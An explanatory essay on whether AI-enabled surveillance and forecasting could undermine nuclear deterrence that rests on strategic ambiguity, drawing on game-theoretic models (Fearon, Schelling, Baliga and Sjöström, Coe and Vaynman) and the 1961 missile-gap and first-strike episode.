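# When AI Transparency Weakens Deterrence That Depends on Ambiguity

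## What is strategic ambiguity, and how does it differ from the fog of war?

Strategic ambiguity is uncertainty that a state deliberately maintains about its forces, its commitments or its conditions for using force. Governments use it to discourage attack, because a rival that does not know where the missiles are, or whether an ally would fight, has to plan for the worse possibility. Artificial intelligence can help analysts search satellite images, combine readings from many sensors and forecast what other governments will do. If those tools work well enough, states may no longer be able to keep rivals uncertain through the secrecy and silence they have relied on for decades. Scholars have disagreed since before the first spy satellite about whether that would make war more likely.

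### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it gains. It depends on the rival's expectation, so an arsenal the rival doesn't suspect cannot deter it. A U.S. Naval Institute essay (1964) describes deterrence in terms of both a presumed capability to respond and the enemy's understanding that the capability exists or might exist. The essay quotes President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, in which he wanted American forces to deter "by making clear to any potential aggressor" that enough of them would survive a first strike and reach their targets.

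Deterrence also depends on resolve, which is how much harm and risk a state will accept over an issue. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that contests between nuclear states depend more on nerve than on power. He gave the example of the United States, which has an economy about fifteen times the size of Russia's and far stronger conventional forces, but can push Russia only so far on issues Russia cares about deeply, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Rivals can count a state's missiles, at least in principle, but they have to infer its resolve.

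Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on this ability, which matching the enemy's arsenal does not provide. A journalist had claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. This assumed that the bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, the chance of one of them surviving the attack on it would be about one in a million.

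The real American force had the same weakness on a larger scale. Michael Gerson recounts the history in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), an essay collection from the U.S. Army War College. Wohlstetter's team found that the Air Force planned to move its bombers to overseas bases before a war and park them close together near the fuel tanks. The team calculated that 120 atomic bombs could have destroyed 75 to 85 percent of the B-47s there.

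Strategists call attacks on an enemy's weapons counterforce. The most extreme form is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy a rival's entire means of nuclear retaliation. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of a force outlasts an attack to retaliate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, lists three ways to achieve it. A state can harden its weapons in silos and bunkers, hide them, or own enough weapons of different types that some will survive. Hardening has lost much of its value. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War. Both changes make hiding more important, and states hide weapons on mobile launchers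 (vehicles that carry and fire missiles and survive by moving) and on missile submarines that stay undetected.

A state that hides its weapons must convince its rival that they would survive an attack, without revealing where they are. It fails if it hides them so well that the rival doubts they exist, or if it reveals their location to prove that they do.

Under mutual assured destruction, two rivals each have a secure second strike, so neither can launch a large-scale attack without expecting devastation in return. The doctrine has limited great-power conflict since the late 1950s, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). But in 1955, a scientific panel under James Killian, an adviser to President Eisenhower, predicted that both superpowers would reach this condition in the mid-1960s. By Gerson's account in the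 Colby and Gerson volume, the panel called it a period of "instability" and urged the United States to delay it for as long as possible.

### Two kinds of stability

Opinion changed within a few years, largely because analysts began to ask how the other side would behave if its own weapons were vulnerable. Wohlstetter compared two such powers to gunfighters in a Western, where whoever waits dies. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the idea, pointed out that fear alone could start a war. Each side has to worry about the other "striking us to keep us from striking him", and so on without end. Schelling therefore called the balance stable when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back, even by striking first, although both societies would remain exposed to attack.

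Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side sees a reason to build more or better nuclear weapons out of fear that the other could one day profit from going first. James Acton, in his chapter for Colby and Gerson, treats them as the same phenomenon on different timescales. For example, a state that learns during a standoff that its rival can find its mobile launchers may feel pressure to fire them before it loses them. If it learns this in a quiet year, it will probably order more launchers.

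Acton warns against treating this as arithmetic. Cold War analysts modeled nuclear exchanges to measure the incentive to strike first, and their models covered what was easy to quantify, such as silo hardness and missile accuracy. Bad advice, emotion and misread signals also push leaders toward war, but they can't be measured by counting weapons.

### Fog and ambiguity

Clausewitz wrote two centuries ago in *On War* that much of the information a commander receives is contradictory. Later writers called this the fog of war, the uncertainty about forces and events that conflict itself produces, whether or not anyone wants it. A commander can be as wrong about the position of his own regiments as about the enemy's.

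Strategic ambiguity, unlike the fog of war, is uncertainty that a government creates on purpose and has to maintain, for example by moving a launcher at night or leaving a sentence out of a speech. The uncertainty mostly affects the rival, since the admirals who hide a submarine know roughly where it is. Promises are a partial exception, because a government that will not say whether it would defend an ally may not have decided. In that case, a rival has no secret to steal and can only try to predict a future choice.

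The fog of war protects a defender only if it happens to make the attacker uncertain. People who confuse it with strategic ambiguity sometimes conclude that war is so uncertain that nobody would dare to start one. Wohlstetter met this argument among military commentators in the 1950s and thought it was plainly mistaken about whose uncertainty matters. American ignorance of the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles would not restrain a Soviet planner. An attacker also chooses when to strike, so he can watch and wait until much of his own uncertainty is gone.

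In practice, the same instrument can reduce both the fog of war and strategic ambiguity. Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours are in a border crisis, and one uses software to sort radar satellite images of a forest at night. The software shows that an apparent armoured assault is a column of fuel trucks, so a general who was about to order a counterattack holds off. It also finds a missile launcher under netting in the next valley. Identifying the trucks reduces the fog of war, while finding the launcher reduces strategic ambiguity, because the neighbour had hidden it deliberately. Forecasts can also reduce both. A model trained on a government's past conduct might indicate that an alarming naval movement is a routine exercise, and also that the government would probably abandon a small ally.

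Lieber and Press doubt that states can buy the tools that find fuel trucks without also buying the ones that find launchers. They observe in their Belfer Center brief that modern conventional forces and counterforce arsenals both depend heavily on surveillance and precise weapons. They expect the United States to keep improving these capabilities whatever it decides about threatening other countries' nuclear forces.

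AI may also increase ambiguity. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two positions. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hold that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Edward Geist replies that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine", so that nuclear deterrence holds. This fog would be deliberate, which makes it closer to strategic ambiguity than to the fog of war Clausewitz described.

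### What states keep ambiguous

The uncertainty that states maintain has three main objects.

- Where the weapons are, and how many there are. Britain carries its whole nuclear force on submarines and does not disclose where they patrol.
- Whether a state will defend an ally or partner. The United States has long avoided a firm commitment either way on whether it would fight for Taiwan.
- What would lead a state to use nuclear weapons, or whether it has any. Israel, which most experts believe has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s, has never officially confirmed it.

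A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. If the policy is vague, a rival has to guess at the threshold. Israel's practice is called nuclear opacity, which means having nuclear weapons, or being widely believed to have them, without acknowledging it.

Sensors threaten the secrecy of a launcher's location more than the ambiguity of a promise to an ally. A launcher is a large metal object that gives off heat. A promise has no location for radar to find, but a forecasting model might find evidence about it in speeches, budgets, deployments and the habits of particular leaders.

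### Four questions about a gain in transparency

Transparency is the degree to which others can observe or correctly infer a state's forces and intentions, with or without its consent. The term covers both treaty inspections and stolen code books, so it is hard to judge the danger without knowing what kind of transparency is involved. Four questions help distinguish most of the kinds.

1. Does it reveal forces or intentions? Observers often want the first as evidence of the second. Photographs of bombers standing unfuelled on a runway suggest that nobody means to attack this week. The same photographs give the bombers' coordinates.

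2. Who sees it: one side, both sides or the public? Equal sensors need not have equal effects. Wohlstetter noted that a totalitarian state can hide its forces much better than a democracy can, so it has more to lose from a camera. Lieber and Press, writing for the Belfer Center, expect better sensing to widen the gap between strong nuclear states, which can both hunt and hide, and weak ones with small arsenals. Public exposure is different again. Open-source intelligence, meaning analysis built on public or commercially sold information such as satellite images, can turn a finding into common knowledge, something everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. A government can quietly ignore what only its spies have seen. It has a harder time ignoring a photograph in the newspapers.

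3. Does the observed side know? The United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center brief. A government that is unaware of such a trail goes on trusting a second strike that it may no longer have. One that finds out can change its routes, or can take fright. An observer who plans to exploit what it sees has every reason to keep quiet about it, whereas an observer who wants to reassure has to let the other side know.

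4. Is there time to respond? Winter-Levy expects states to answer better detection with jamming and decoys, he told 80,000 Hours, down to playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Such measures take time to build. He allowed that a sudden advance could open a window before they were ready, and pointed to the 1960s through the 1980s, when the U.S. Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well. The Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean.

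### Two intuitions about openness

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The plan became known as Open Skies. Gerson explains in Colby and Gerson that it was meant to make each country safer by letting the other see that no attack was coming. Two months earlier, a staff study for Eisenhower had recommended that the United States give up its chance to surprise the Soviet Union in return for good assurance that the Soviet Union could not surprise it. Schelling later argued more generally that a state needs both to see that its rival is not preparing to strike and to reassure the rival "through his own eyes".

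In 1958, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko illustrated why ignorance is dangerous when he protested American bomber flights over the Arctic. He asked what would happen if Soviet forces did the same. Meteors and electronic disturbances can produce images on radar. If both sides sent up bombers in response, the crews would meet over the ice, and each would naturally conclude that the other side had started a war.

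Moscow had nevertheless turned Open Skies down. Soviet officials said that it would not curb the arms race and that it left out America's allies. They also argued that transparency itself was dangerous, because each country would live under constant threat that the other would use what it learned to launch a surprise attack. That argument was convenient for a secretive government, but it was not foolish. Two weeks after his Geneva speech, Eisenhower argued in the National Security Council that if war was impending the United States should "knock out their SAC first", meaning the Soviet counterpart of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. Crews with those orders would have wanted the photographs that Open Skies offered.

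The two governments tried again in November 1958, at a conference of experts in Geneva on preventing surprise attack. The Americans wanted a technical discussion of how to inspect weapons. The Soviet delegates answered that inspection could at best warn that an attack was imminent, and they proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The experts went home on December 18 without an agreement.

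## When does uncertainty deter an attack, and when does it cause one?

Eisenhower proposed the Open Skies plan on the assumption that ignorance of a rival's forces could start a war. Soviet officials answered that the information would help an aggressor. Economists and political scientists have since built formal models of both claims. Each claim holds in some models, depending mainly on what a state is hiding and what its rival would do if it found out.

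### How hidden facts can cause a war

War harms both sides, so two rational governments should prefer a settlement that matches the result they expect from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One of his two main answers is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it.

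He imagines two states dividing $100, where fighting would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. With these costs, no deal is possible once each side puts its own chances of winning above 70 percent.

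Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. So if they disagree, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't, such as the state of their own army or an ally's private promise. Both would gain by pooling what they know, but neither can trust what the other says.

Uncertainty about resolve causes the same problem even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose one state can seize as much of the $100 as it likes, and its rival then has to accept the loss or fight. Each side would have an even chance of winning a war, which would cost the aggressor $20 and the rival either $10 or $30. Only the rival knows which. It will fight unless it keeps at least $40 if its cost is $10, or at least $20 if its cost is $30.

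A cautious aggressor therefore takes $60 and avoids war. But if it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival is the less resolute kind, it does better by taking $80, which brings it $65 on average, even counting the 30 percent of cases in which the rival fights. Asking the rival won't help, because both kinds would claim to be resolute. Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders might have avoided the First World War if they could have asked the British and Russians what they would do and believed the answers.

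A tool that revealed the rival's true costs would prevent this war. The aggressor would take $60 from a resolute rival and $80 from an irresolute one, and neither rival would fight. The irresolute rival has good reason to fear such a tool. Fearon also notes that states hide facts that, if exposed, would leave them militarily vulnerable or spoil their chance of a successful first strike, so his article explains both why openness could prevent wars and why governments resist it.

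In *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, Erik Gartzke treats these conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, removing some private information would make war less likely on average, but nobody could identify a particular crisis that it had kept from becoming a war.

### Risk that neither side controls

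Schelling described a kind of uncertainty that doesn't depend on secrets. A government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a small issue, because it would be destroying itself, but it can credibly take steps that might lead to one, such as raising its alert level or fighting a limited war. *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, calls this a threat that leaves something to chance (Schelling, 1980). Its key feature is that "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". Schelling compares it to two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip us both over", the other won't believe it, but will pay attention if the first starts rocking the boat.

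A small risk of disaster can be enough to deter. Suppose a rival that defies the threat gains 1 if no disaster follows and loses X if one does. The rival does better by complying once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + X). If the loss would be 19 times the gain, any risk above 5 percent is enough. The threatener wants the smallest risk that works, because it may have misjudged its rival and the accident may happen before the rival has time to comply.

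In Schelling's purest case, a black box contains a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a fixed chance of starting a total war each time, until the Russians meet American demands. Nobody can stop it before then, and the Russians know the exact odds. Even a perfect intelligence service would learn nothing more of use, because the Americans have no secrets about the box.

Transparency can remove uncertainty about hidden facts, but not about uncontrolled risks. Whether a government would fight for a particular island may be a hidden fact that a good spy or forecasting model might discover. But neither could discover whether a tired radar operator will misread a flock of birds next week, because that is not yet a fact.

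Real crises usually involve both uncertainty that deters an attack and uncertainty that can cause one. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1988) modelled a nuclear crisis as a series of moves between two states, each unsure of the other's resolve. In his model, the more resolute state may lose, and reducing misperception may make the crisis less stable. So slightly better information on each side won't necessarily calm a confrontation.

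Powell later modeled crises in which states choose how much military force to use, assuming that more force also raises the risk of disaster. He found in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. According to the summary of a lecture he gave at the Saltzman Institute, a challenger that is unsure which side is more resolute may use a great deal of force, and both states then run a high risk of losing control of the crisis.

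In the main game of a more recent model, *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025), both sides know everything about each other. The defender chooses its conventional forces, the challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight. A war can end in victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. The chance that a war ends in an exchange is n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))), where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n measures how accident-prone the conflict is, and α measures how quickly conventional wars end. Evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for accidents. With n at 0.05 and α at 0.25, for example, about 4.8 percent of wars between equals end in a nuclear exchange, compared with about 1.8 percent when the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning.

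The danger of accidents can either strengthen or weaken deterrence. Schram explains that it makes war worse for both sides, which discourages a challenge but also makes the defender's threat to fight less believable. Transparency can't eliminate this danger, but it might change it. Schram expects the danger to be higher where states decentralize or automate the decision to launch, and a government that believes its rival can see its missiles might be tempted to do either.

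### An attacker that cannot tell who is armed

Uncertainty about a state's strength affects deterrence differently from uncertainty about its resolve. For example, suppose an attacker gains 10 by attacking an unarmed state, loses 40 by attacking an armed one, and gets nothing if it does not attack. If p is the chance that the state is armed, the expected value of an attack is 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p, so the attacker attacks only if p is below 0.2.

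If p is 0.3, an attack would lose 5 on average, so the attacker leaves everyone alone. The unarmed 70 percent are safe because the attacker can't tell them from the armed 30 percent. Perfect transparency reveals which states are unarmed, and the attacker strikes all of them. The armed states gain nothing because they were already safe.

Now suppose p is 0.1. The attacker gains 5 on average from an attack, so it strikes every state, and one time in ten it hits one that can hurt it badly. Perfect transparency prevents the attacks on armed states without making unarmed states worse off, since the attacker was going to strike them anyway.

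Real detectors make mistakes. Suppose that p is 0.3 again and that the attacker has a detector that is right 90 percent of the time about both armed and unarmed states. Out of 100 states, 70 are unarmed, and the detector correctly reports 63 of them as unarmed. It also wrongly reports 3 of the 30 armed states as unarmed. A state reported as unarmed therefore has a 3 in 66 chance, or about 4.5 percent, of having weapons. Because that is well below 20 percent, an attacker that would have attacked none of the 100 states without a detector now attacks 66 of them, including 3 that are armed.

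| Chance the state is armed | Attacker's information | Attacks on unarmed states (% of all cases) | Attacks on armed states (% of all cases) | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 90% accurate detector | 63 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | Perfect | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | None | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 90% accurate detector | 81 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | Perfect | 90 | 0 | 9 |

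A much less accurate detector would also end the peace. When p is 0.3, the attacker starts to act on reports of "unarmed" once the detector is right a little over 63 percent of the time. At 64 percent, the attacker would strike about 45 unarmed states and 11 armed ones in every hundred cases. Attacks on armed states are therefore most common when the detector is barely accurate enough to act on, and become rarer as it improves.

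The result also depends on how much the attacker would lose by attacking an armed state. If that loss were 990 instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 percent, and the 4.5 percent chance of a mistake would deter the attack.

### When the weaker state can choose to arm

The example takes the share of armed states as given, as does Joel Sobel's 1992 model of ambiguity, in which weak countries benefit from doubt and strong ones resent it. But governments decide whether to arm, partly based on what their rivals can see. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström built that decision into a game in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008).

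The game has two players. A is a big power with advanced weapons, and B is a small power without them. A may be a dove, which doesn't want to attack, or a hawk, which will attack whether or not B is armed. It may also be an opportunist, which attacks if it knows that B is unarmed but holds back if it knows that B is armed and has no special reason to fear it. B may be normal or "crazy", which in the model means that it values weapons more highly and is more likely to do something like share them with terrorists. Neither player knows the other's type. They move in this order:

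1. A can send B a message, which costs nothing and commits A to nothing.
2. B decides whether to invest in weapons. The programme costs k and succeeds with probability σ.
3. B learns privately whether it succeeded.
4. B admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes.
5. A decides whether to attack.

An attack always hurts B. If B is armed, its weapons reduce its loss by γ and inflict a loss on A. If A leaves an armed B alone, A still suffers some loss because the weapons might spread, and this loss is larger if B is crazy.

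Suppose first that A always finds out whether B is armed. Hawks attack either way, but opportunists attack only if B is unarmed. Arming therefore protects B from every opportunist, so B always invests in weapons as long as the programme isn't too expensive.

Suppose B never admits inspectors. Weapons that A can't see don't change A's decision, so they help B only if A attacks. Investing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is greater than k/(σγ). If the programme costs 3, works half the time and yields weapons worth 20 in a war, B invests only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 30 percent. B can't always stay unarmed, because A would realise this and attack. If weapons are costly enough, a normal B therefore invests only some of the time, but often enough to make some opportunists hold back. Baliga and Sjöström therefore call ambiguity a substitute for weapons. It is an imperfect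 substitute, because doubt about B's weapons deters attacks only if B is sometimes armed.

An armed B doesn't reveal its weapons, because doing so would make A suspect that B is crazy, and A might then attack to get rid of the weapons.

Hawks and doves both do better under ambiguity. They would act the same way whatever the inspectors found, so they lose nothing by not knowing, and they benefit because ambiguity makes B less likely to arm. Opportunists would act on the inspectors' findings, so they do lose something under ambiguity. All three types benefit only if weapons are expensive enough that ambiguity greatly reduces arming.

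Ambiguity could help or hurt B. If B is unarmed, doubt protects it from the milder opportunists, but if it is armed, some of the tougher ones attack when they would have held back had they known about its weapons. Ambiguity can therefore be good for the big power and bad for the small one, which is the reverse of what most people would expect.

Whether A prefers ambiguity depends on how much weapons cost. If they are very expensive, B won't arm even if A can see everything, so A has nothing to gain from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, B will probably arm anyway, and opportunists prefer inspections. Every type of A prefers ambiguity only when the cost is between these extremes.

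In that model, A can't credibly promise to leave B alone after learning that B is unarmed. By not looking, A in effect makes that promise, but only if it has no other way to find out. A big power with satellites and detection software can look without B's permission, so it can't reassure B by declining to send inspectors.

### When inspections help the attacker

In 2014, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reached nearly the opposite conclusion about arming. They argued that if one state could perfectly observe another's decision to arm, it could threaten certain punishment, so the other would not arm and nobody would need to fight. The conclusions differ because staying unarmed lets a state avoid punishment in their argument, while in Baliga and Sjöström's game it leads an opportunist to attack.

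States rarely let rivals inspect their weapons, even though inspections might prevent arms races. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), which notes that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, argues that states refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles has also learned how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it wants to.

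Their model again has a state A that watches and a state B that might arm. In each round, A can offer a settlement or take a costly action, such as attacking or building more weapons of its own. B chooses whether to allow monitoring, and may then invest in arms secretly. Monitoring makes A more likely to notice secret arming, but it can also improve A's prospects in a war. An agreement that relies on inspections therefore has to reveal enough to detect secret arming without giving A too much of a military advantage.

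- A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B would rather comply. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
- A must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. This sets a maximum.

If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. If monitoring gave A no military advantage, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strongly B was tempted to cheat.

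Schelling had seen the problem decades earlier and suggested that inspectors could check only a sample of each side's forces, which would reveal cheating without making a surprise attack much easier. He also noticed that a state may have to show its rival a weapon to prove that it works, which may help the rival prepare a defence.

The severity of the problem depends on what else is near what inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Producing the material is slow and takes place in a few large reactors and enrichment plants, whereas building the weapons is quick and could happen at many military bases. Weapons work also looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to go almost everywhere. Alex Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that combining monitoring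 with security is harder for small nuclear forces.

Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because they would have revealed how weak its own forces were. The powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty in Cold War negotiations and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons. They calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending, but it is hard to dismiss as a rare obstacle to arms control.

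As with the warships, A and B can make an agreement without inspections if A can monitor B well enough from outside. AI that could reliably count missile factories from orbit would make more such agreements possible. But if the AI could also track the missiles after they left the factory, A would have a reason to break the agreement.

### What an exposed state can do

The 70 percent of states that the perfect detector exposed could make concessions instead of waiting for an attack. Suppose an unarmed state would lose 30 in an attack and the attacker would gain only 10. A concession worth 15 would then leave both better off than a war. Fearon would predict this, since states in his basic model avoid war when they have complete information. Transparency might then produce 70 surrenders instead of 70 attacks. Counting only wars would miss the harm to a state that had to give up a province.

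Concessions also have to last. Fearon's second main explanation for war is that states can't always commit to keeping a bargain they would both prefer to fighting. An attacker that accepts 15 this year can threaten the victim again next year, when its detector still works and the victim may be weaker. A victim that foresees this may decide to fight while it still can.

Exposed states can also arm, as Baliga and Sjöström would expect. If all 70 did so, the attacker would have nobody left to attack, and peace would return, though with 70 new arsenals. But weapons programmes take years, and some fail. An attacker that can see the programmes has a reason to strike before they finish.

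The third option is for a state to settle before the detector works, while its bluff can still deter an attack. At a prior of 0.3, an attacker without a detector gains nothing by attacking, so the state can negotiate from a fairly strong position. An attacker that expects a perfect detector next year has less reason to agree, because it can wait and gain 7 on average. It may also break an earlier promise once it has the detector.

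A state may also have more than one rival. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a state facing one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack if it were becoming strong. Revealing either condition would reassure one adversary and provoke the other.

### When transparency does harm

These models suggest that transparency is most likely to cause an attack when doubt currently prevents one. The attacker must think it fairly likely that its rival could hurt it, and some of its rivals must be weaker than it fears. If the attacker already thinks its odds are good enough to attack, the same information can prevent some attacks but cannot cause new ones.

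The harm also depends on what the exposed state can do next. It can adjust if it has time to arm or hide, or if its rival can be trusted to keep a bargain. The danger is greatest when a state suddenly gains a new way to observe its rival and can't credibly promise not to use the advantage.

The effect of transparency also depends on whether the attacker can use the information to destroy the weapons. In the armed-or-unarmed example, a perfect detector doesn't endanger an armed state, because the attacker learns only that the state is armed, which is a reason to leave it alone. With mobile launchers, knowing where the weapons are also helps the attacker destroy them. If the attacker could find every launcher, an armed state would be almost as vulnerable as an unarmed one.

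## What happened when satellites exposed the weakness of Soviet missile forces?

In 1961, about a year after the first successful American spy satellite, US analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, and that these stood at large, unprotected sites. A White House adviser then sketched a plan for destroying them. No other episode comes as close to testing what happens when new surveillance technology exposes a nuclear power's weakness. In 1972, however, satellites helped the two governments limit their missiles by treaty, so the history also contains evidence against the view that transparency weakens deterrence.

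### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik with the same type of rocket that October. Over the next few years, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the missile buildup that followed. In November 1959 he announced that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, but his government had fielded almost no intercontinental missiles. American analysts later concluded that the first model had probably been too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers.

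At the time, the United States had no reliable way to check how many missiles the Soviet Union had. American U-2 spy planes had crossed Soviet territory about two dozen times since 1956, but had photographed only part of it. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) warned of a missile "gap" that would be at its worst from 1960 to 1964. He conceded that the United States would still be able to devastate the Soviet Union, but argued that because it would not strike first, its safety depended on which of its forces would survive a Soviet attack. He later made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

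The boasts also brought Moscow some political benefit. The CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, states that Soviet leaders had begun to use their missiles for intimidation before any were operational. Khrushchev was using uncertainty to hide how few weapons he had, much as an unarmed state can deter an attacker who fears it might be armed.

### How the American estimates fell

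Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960, and President Eisenhower ended the flights. Corona, a satellite that photographed the ground and dropped the film back to Earth, replaced them. The programme's first twelve attempts to reach orbit or return film failed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Satellites, Spy*. The programme succeeded in August 1960, and the first roll of film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

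The estimates took another year to reflect the satellite evidence. The table combines figures from the CIA's May *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the June estimate, and a September revision that the State Department later published as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961).

| When analysts made the estimate | Soviet intercontinental launchers in 1961, main estimate | Army and Navy view | Air Force view | Main forecast for mid-1963 |
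|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | A few | At least 120 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | No separate figure | About 50 | 75–125 |

The main figures for 1960 come from the CIA. In June 1961 analysts still could not confirm the location of any launch site outside the Soviet test range. They based their figure on their sense of the programme's pace and a guess about how much they had missed. The services faced roughly the same gaps in the evidence, but the Air Force thought the lack of coverage meant there could be many more missiles, while the Army and Navy put the number at no more than a few.

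By September, analysts had positively identified three complexes under construction and ruled out many suspected ones. They thought they had good coverage of a little more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. Besides satellite imagery, the September estimate drew on material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, according to a popular history by Gresham.

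Even the new figure was probably too high. According to The American Prospect (1994), the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles in place, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The American war plan at the time included 79 Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles and more than a thousand bombers.

The same evidence made analysts more confident that the Soviet Union was strong in medium-range missiles, with 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe. An American president who destroyed every missile that could hit the United States would still have had to worry about Soviet strikes on London and Paris.

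### A plan to strike first

The estimates changed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In June Khrushchev demanded a settlement by December that would have ended Western rights in West Berlin, and in August East Germany began building the wall. NATO could not hold the city with conventional forces. If a battle there went badly, the United States would turn to SIOP-62, a single plan for nuclear war that assigned 3,423 weapons to targets across the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. Planners expected a full launch to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population.

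Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, thought that no president would want to order this after losing a skirmish on a German road. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he asked whether a small surprise attack could destroy the weapons that threatened the United States while killing far fewer people. He worked it out roughly as follows.

1. The essential targets were 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases from which those bombers would refuel or stage, and 8 missile sites with two aiming points each. That made 88 aiming points.
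2. The staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 for the first wave.
3. About a third of those 62 lay close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both. So 41 bombers would be enough.
4. Allowing for the loss of a quarter on the way, 55 would have to set out. They would fly in low, at scattered points, to get under Soviet radar, and would drop all their bombs within 15 minutes of each other.

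Kaysen estimated that the first raid might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000. He was much less confident about American losses. If even a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people could die, largely because a few high-yield bombs could wipe out New York and Chicago. He also warned that the Soviet Union could have more missile sites than he had counted, that its bombers could have moved to other bases, and that its submarines might be at sea.

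Satellite photographs mattered to this plan, but less than the story of the missile gap might suggest. Of Kaysen's 88 aiming points, 72 were airfields. In a 1986 interview for the WGBH television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said that he and his colleagues had not been very confident in the plan, but that it had been worth thinking about partly because the United States had identified only a very small number of operational missile sites.

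He also insisted that he had never recommended carrying it out. Colleagues such as Marcus Raskin objected that making a plan is the first step toward using it. Kaysen replied that a government whose only plan was for an enormous attack might end up using that plan. Both concerns seem reasonable, and the events of 1961 don't show which was greater.

The declassified papers give a fairly undramatic account of how the idea of a first strike was dropped. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reports that Kennedy sent the military a list of questions on September 19, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. He met his commanders the next day. Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command, did not believe the new figure of about 20 Soviet launch pads and wanted to send U-2 spy planes back over the Soviet Union. He also advised that if general nuclear war became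 inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key targets. Kennedy made no recorded comment on that advice, but he asked how quickly the Soviets could fire.

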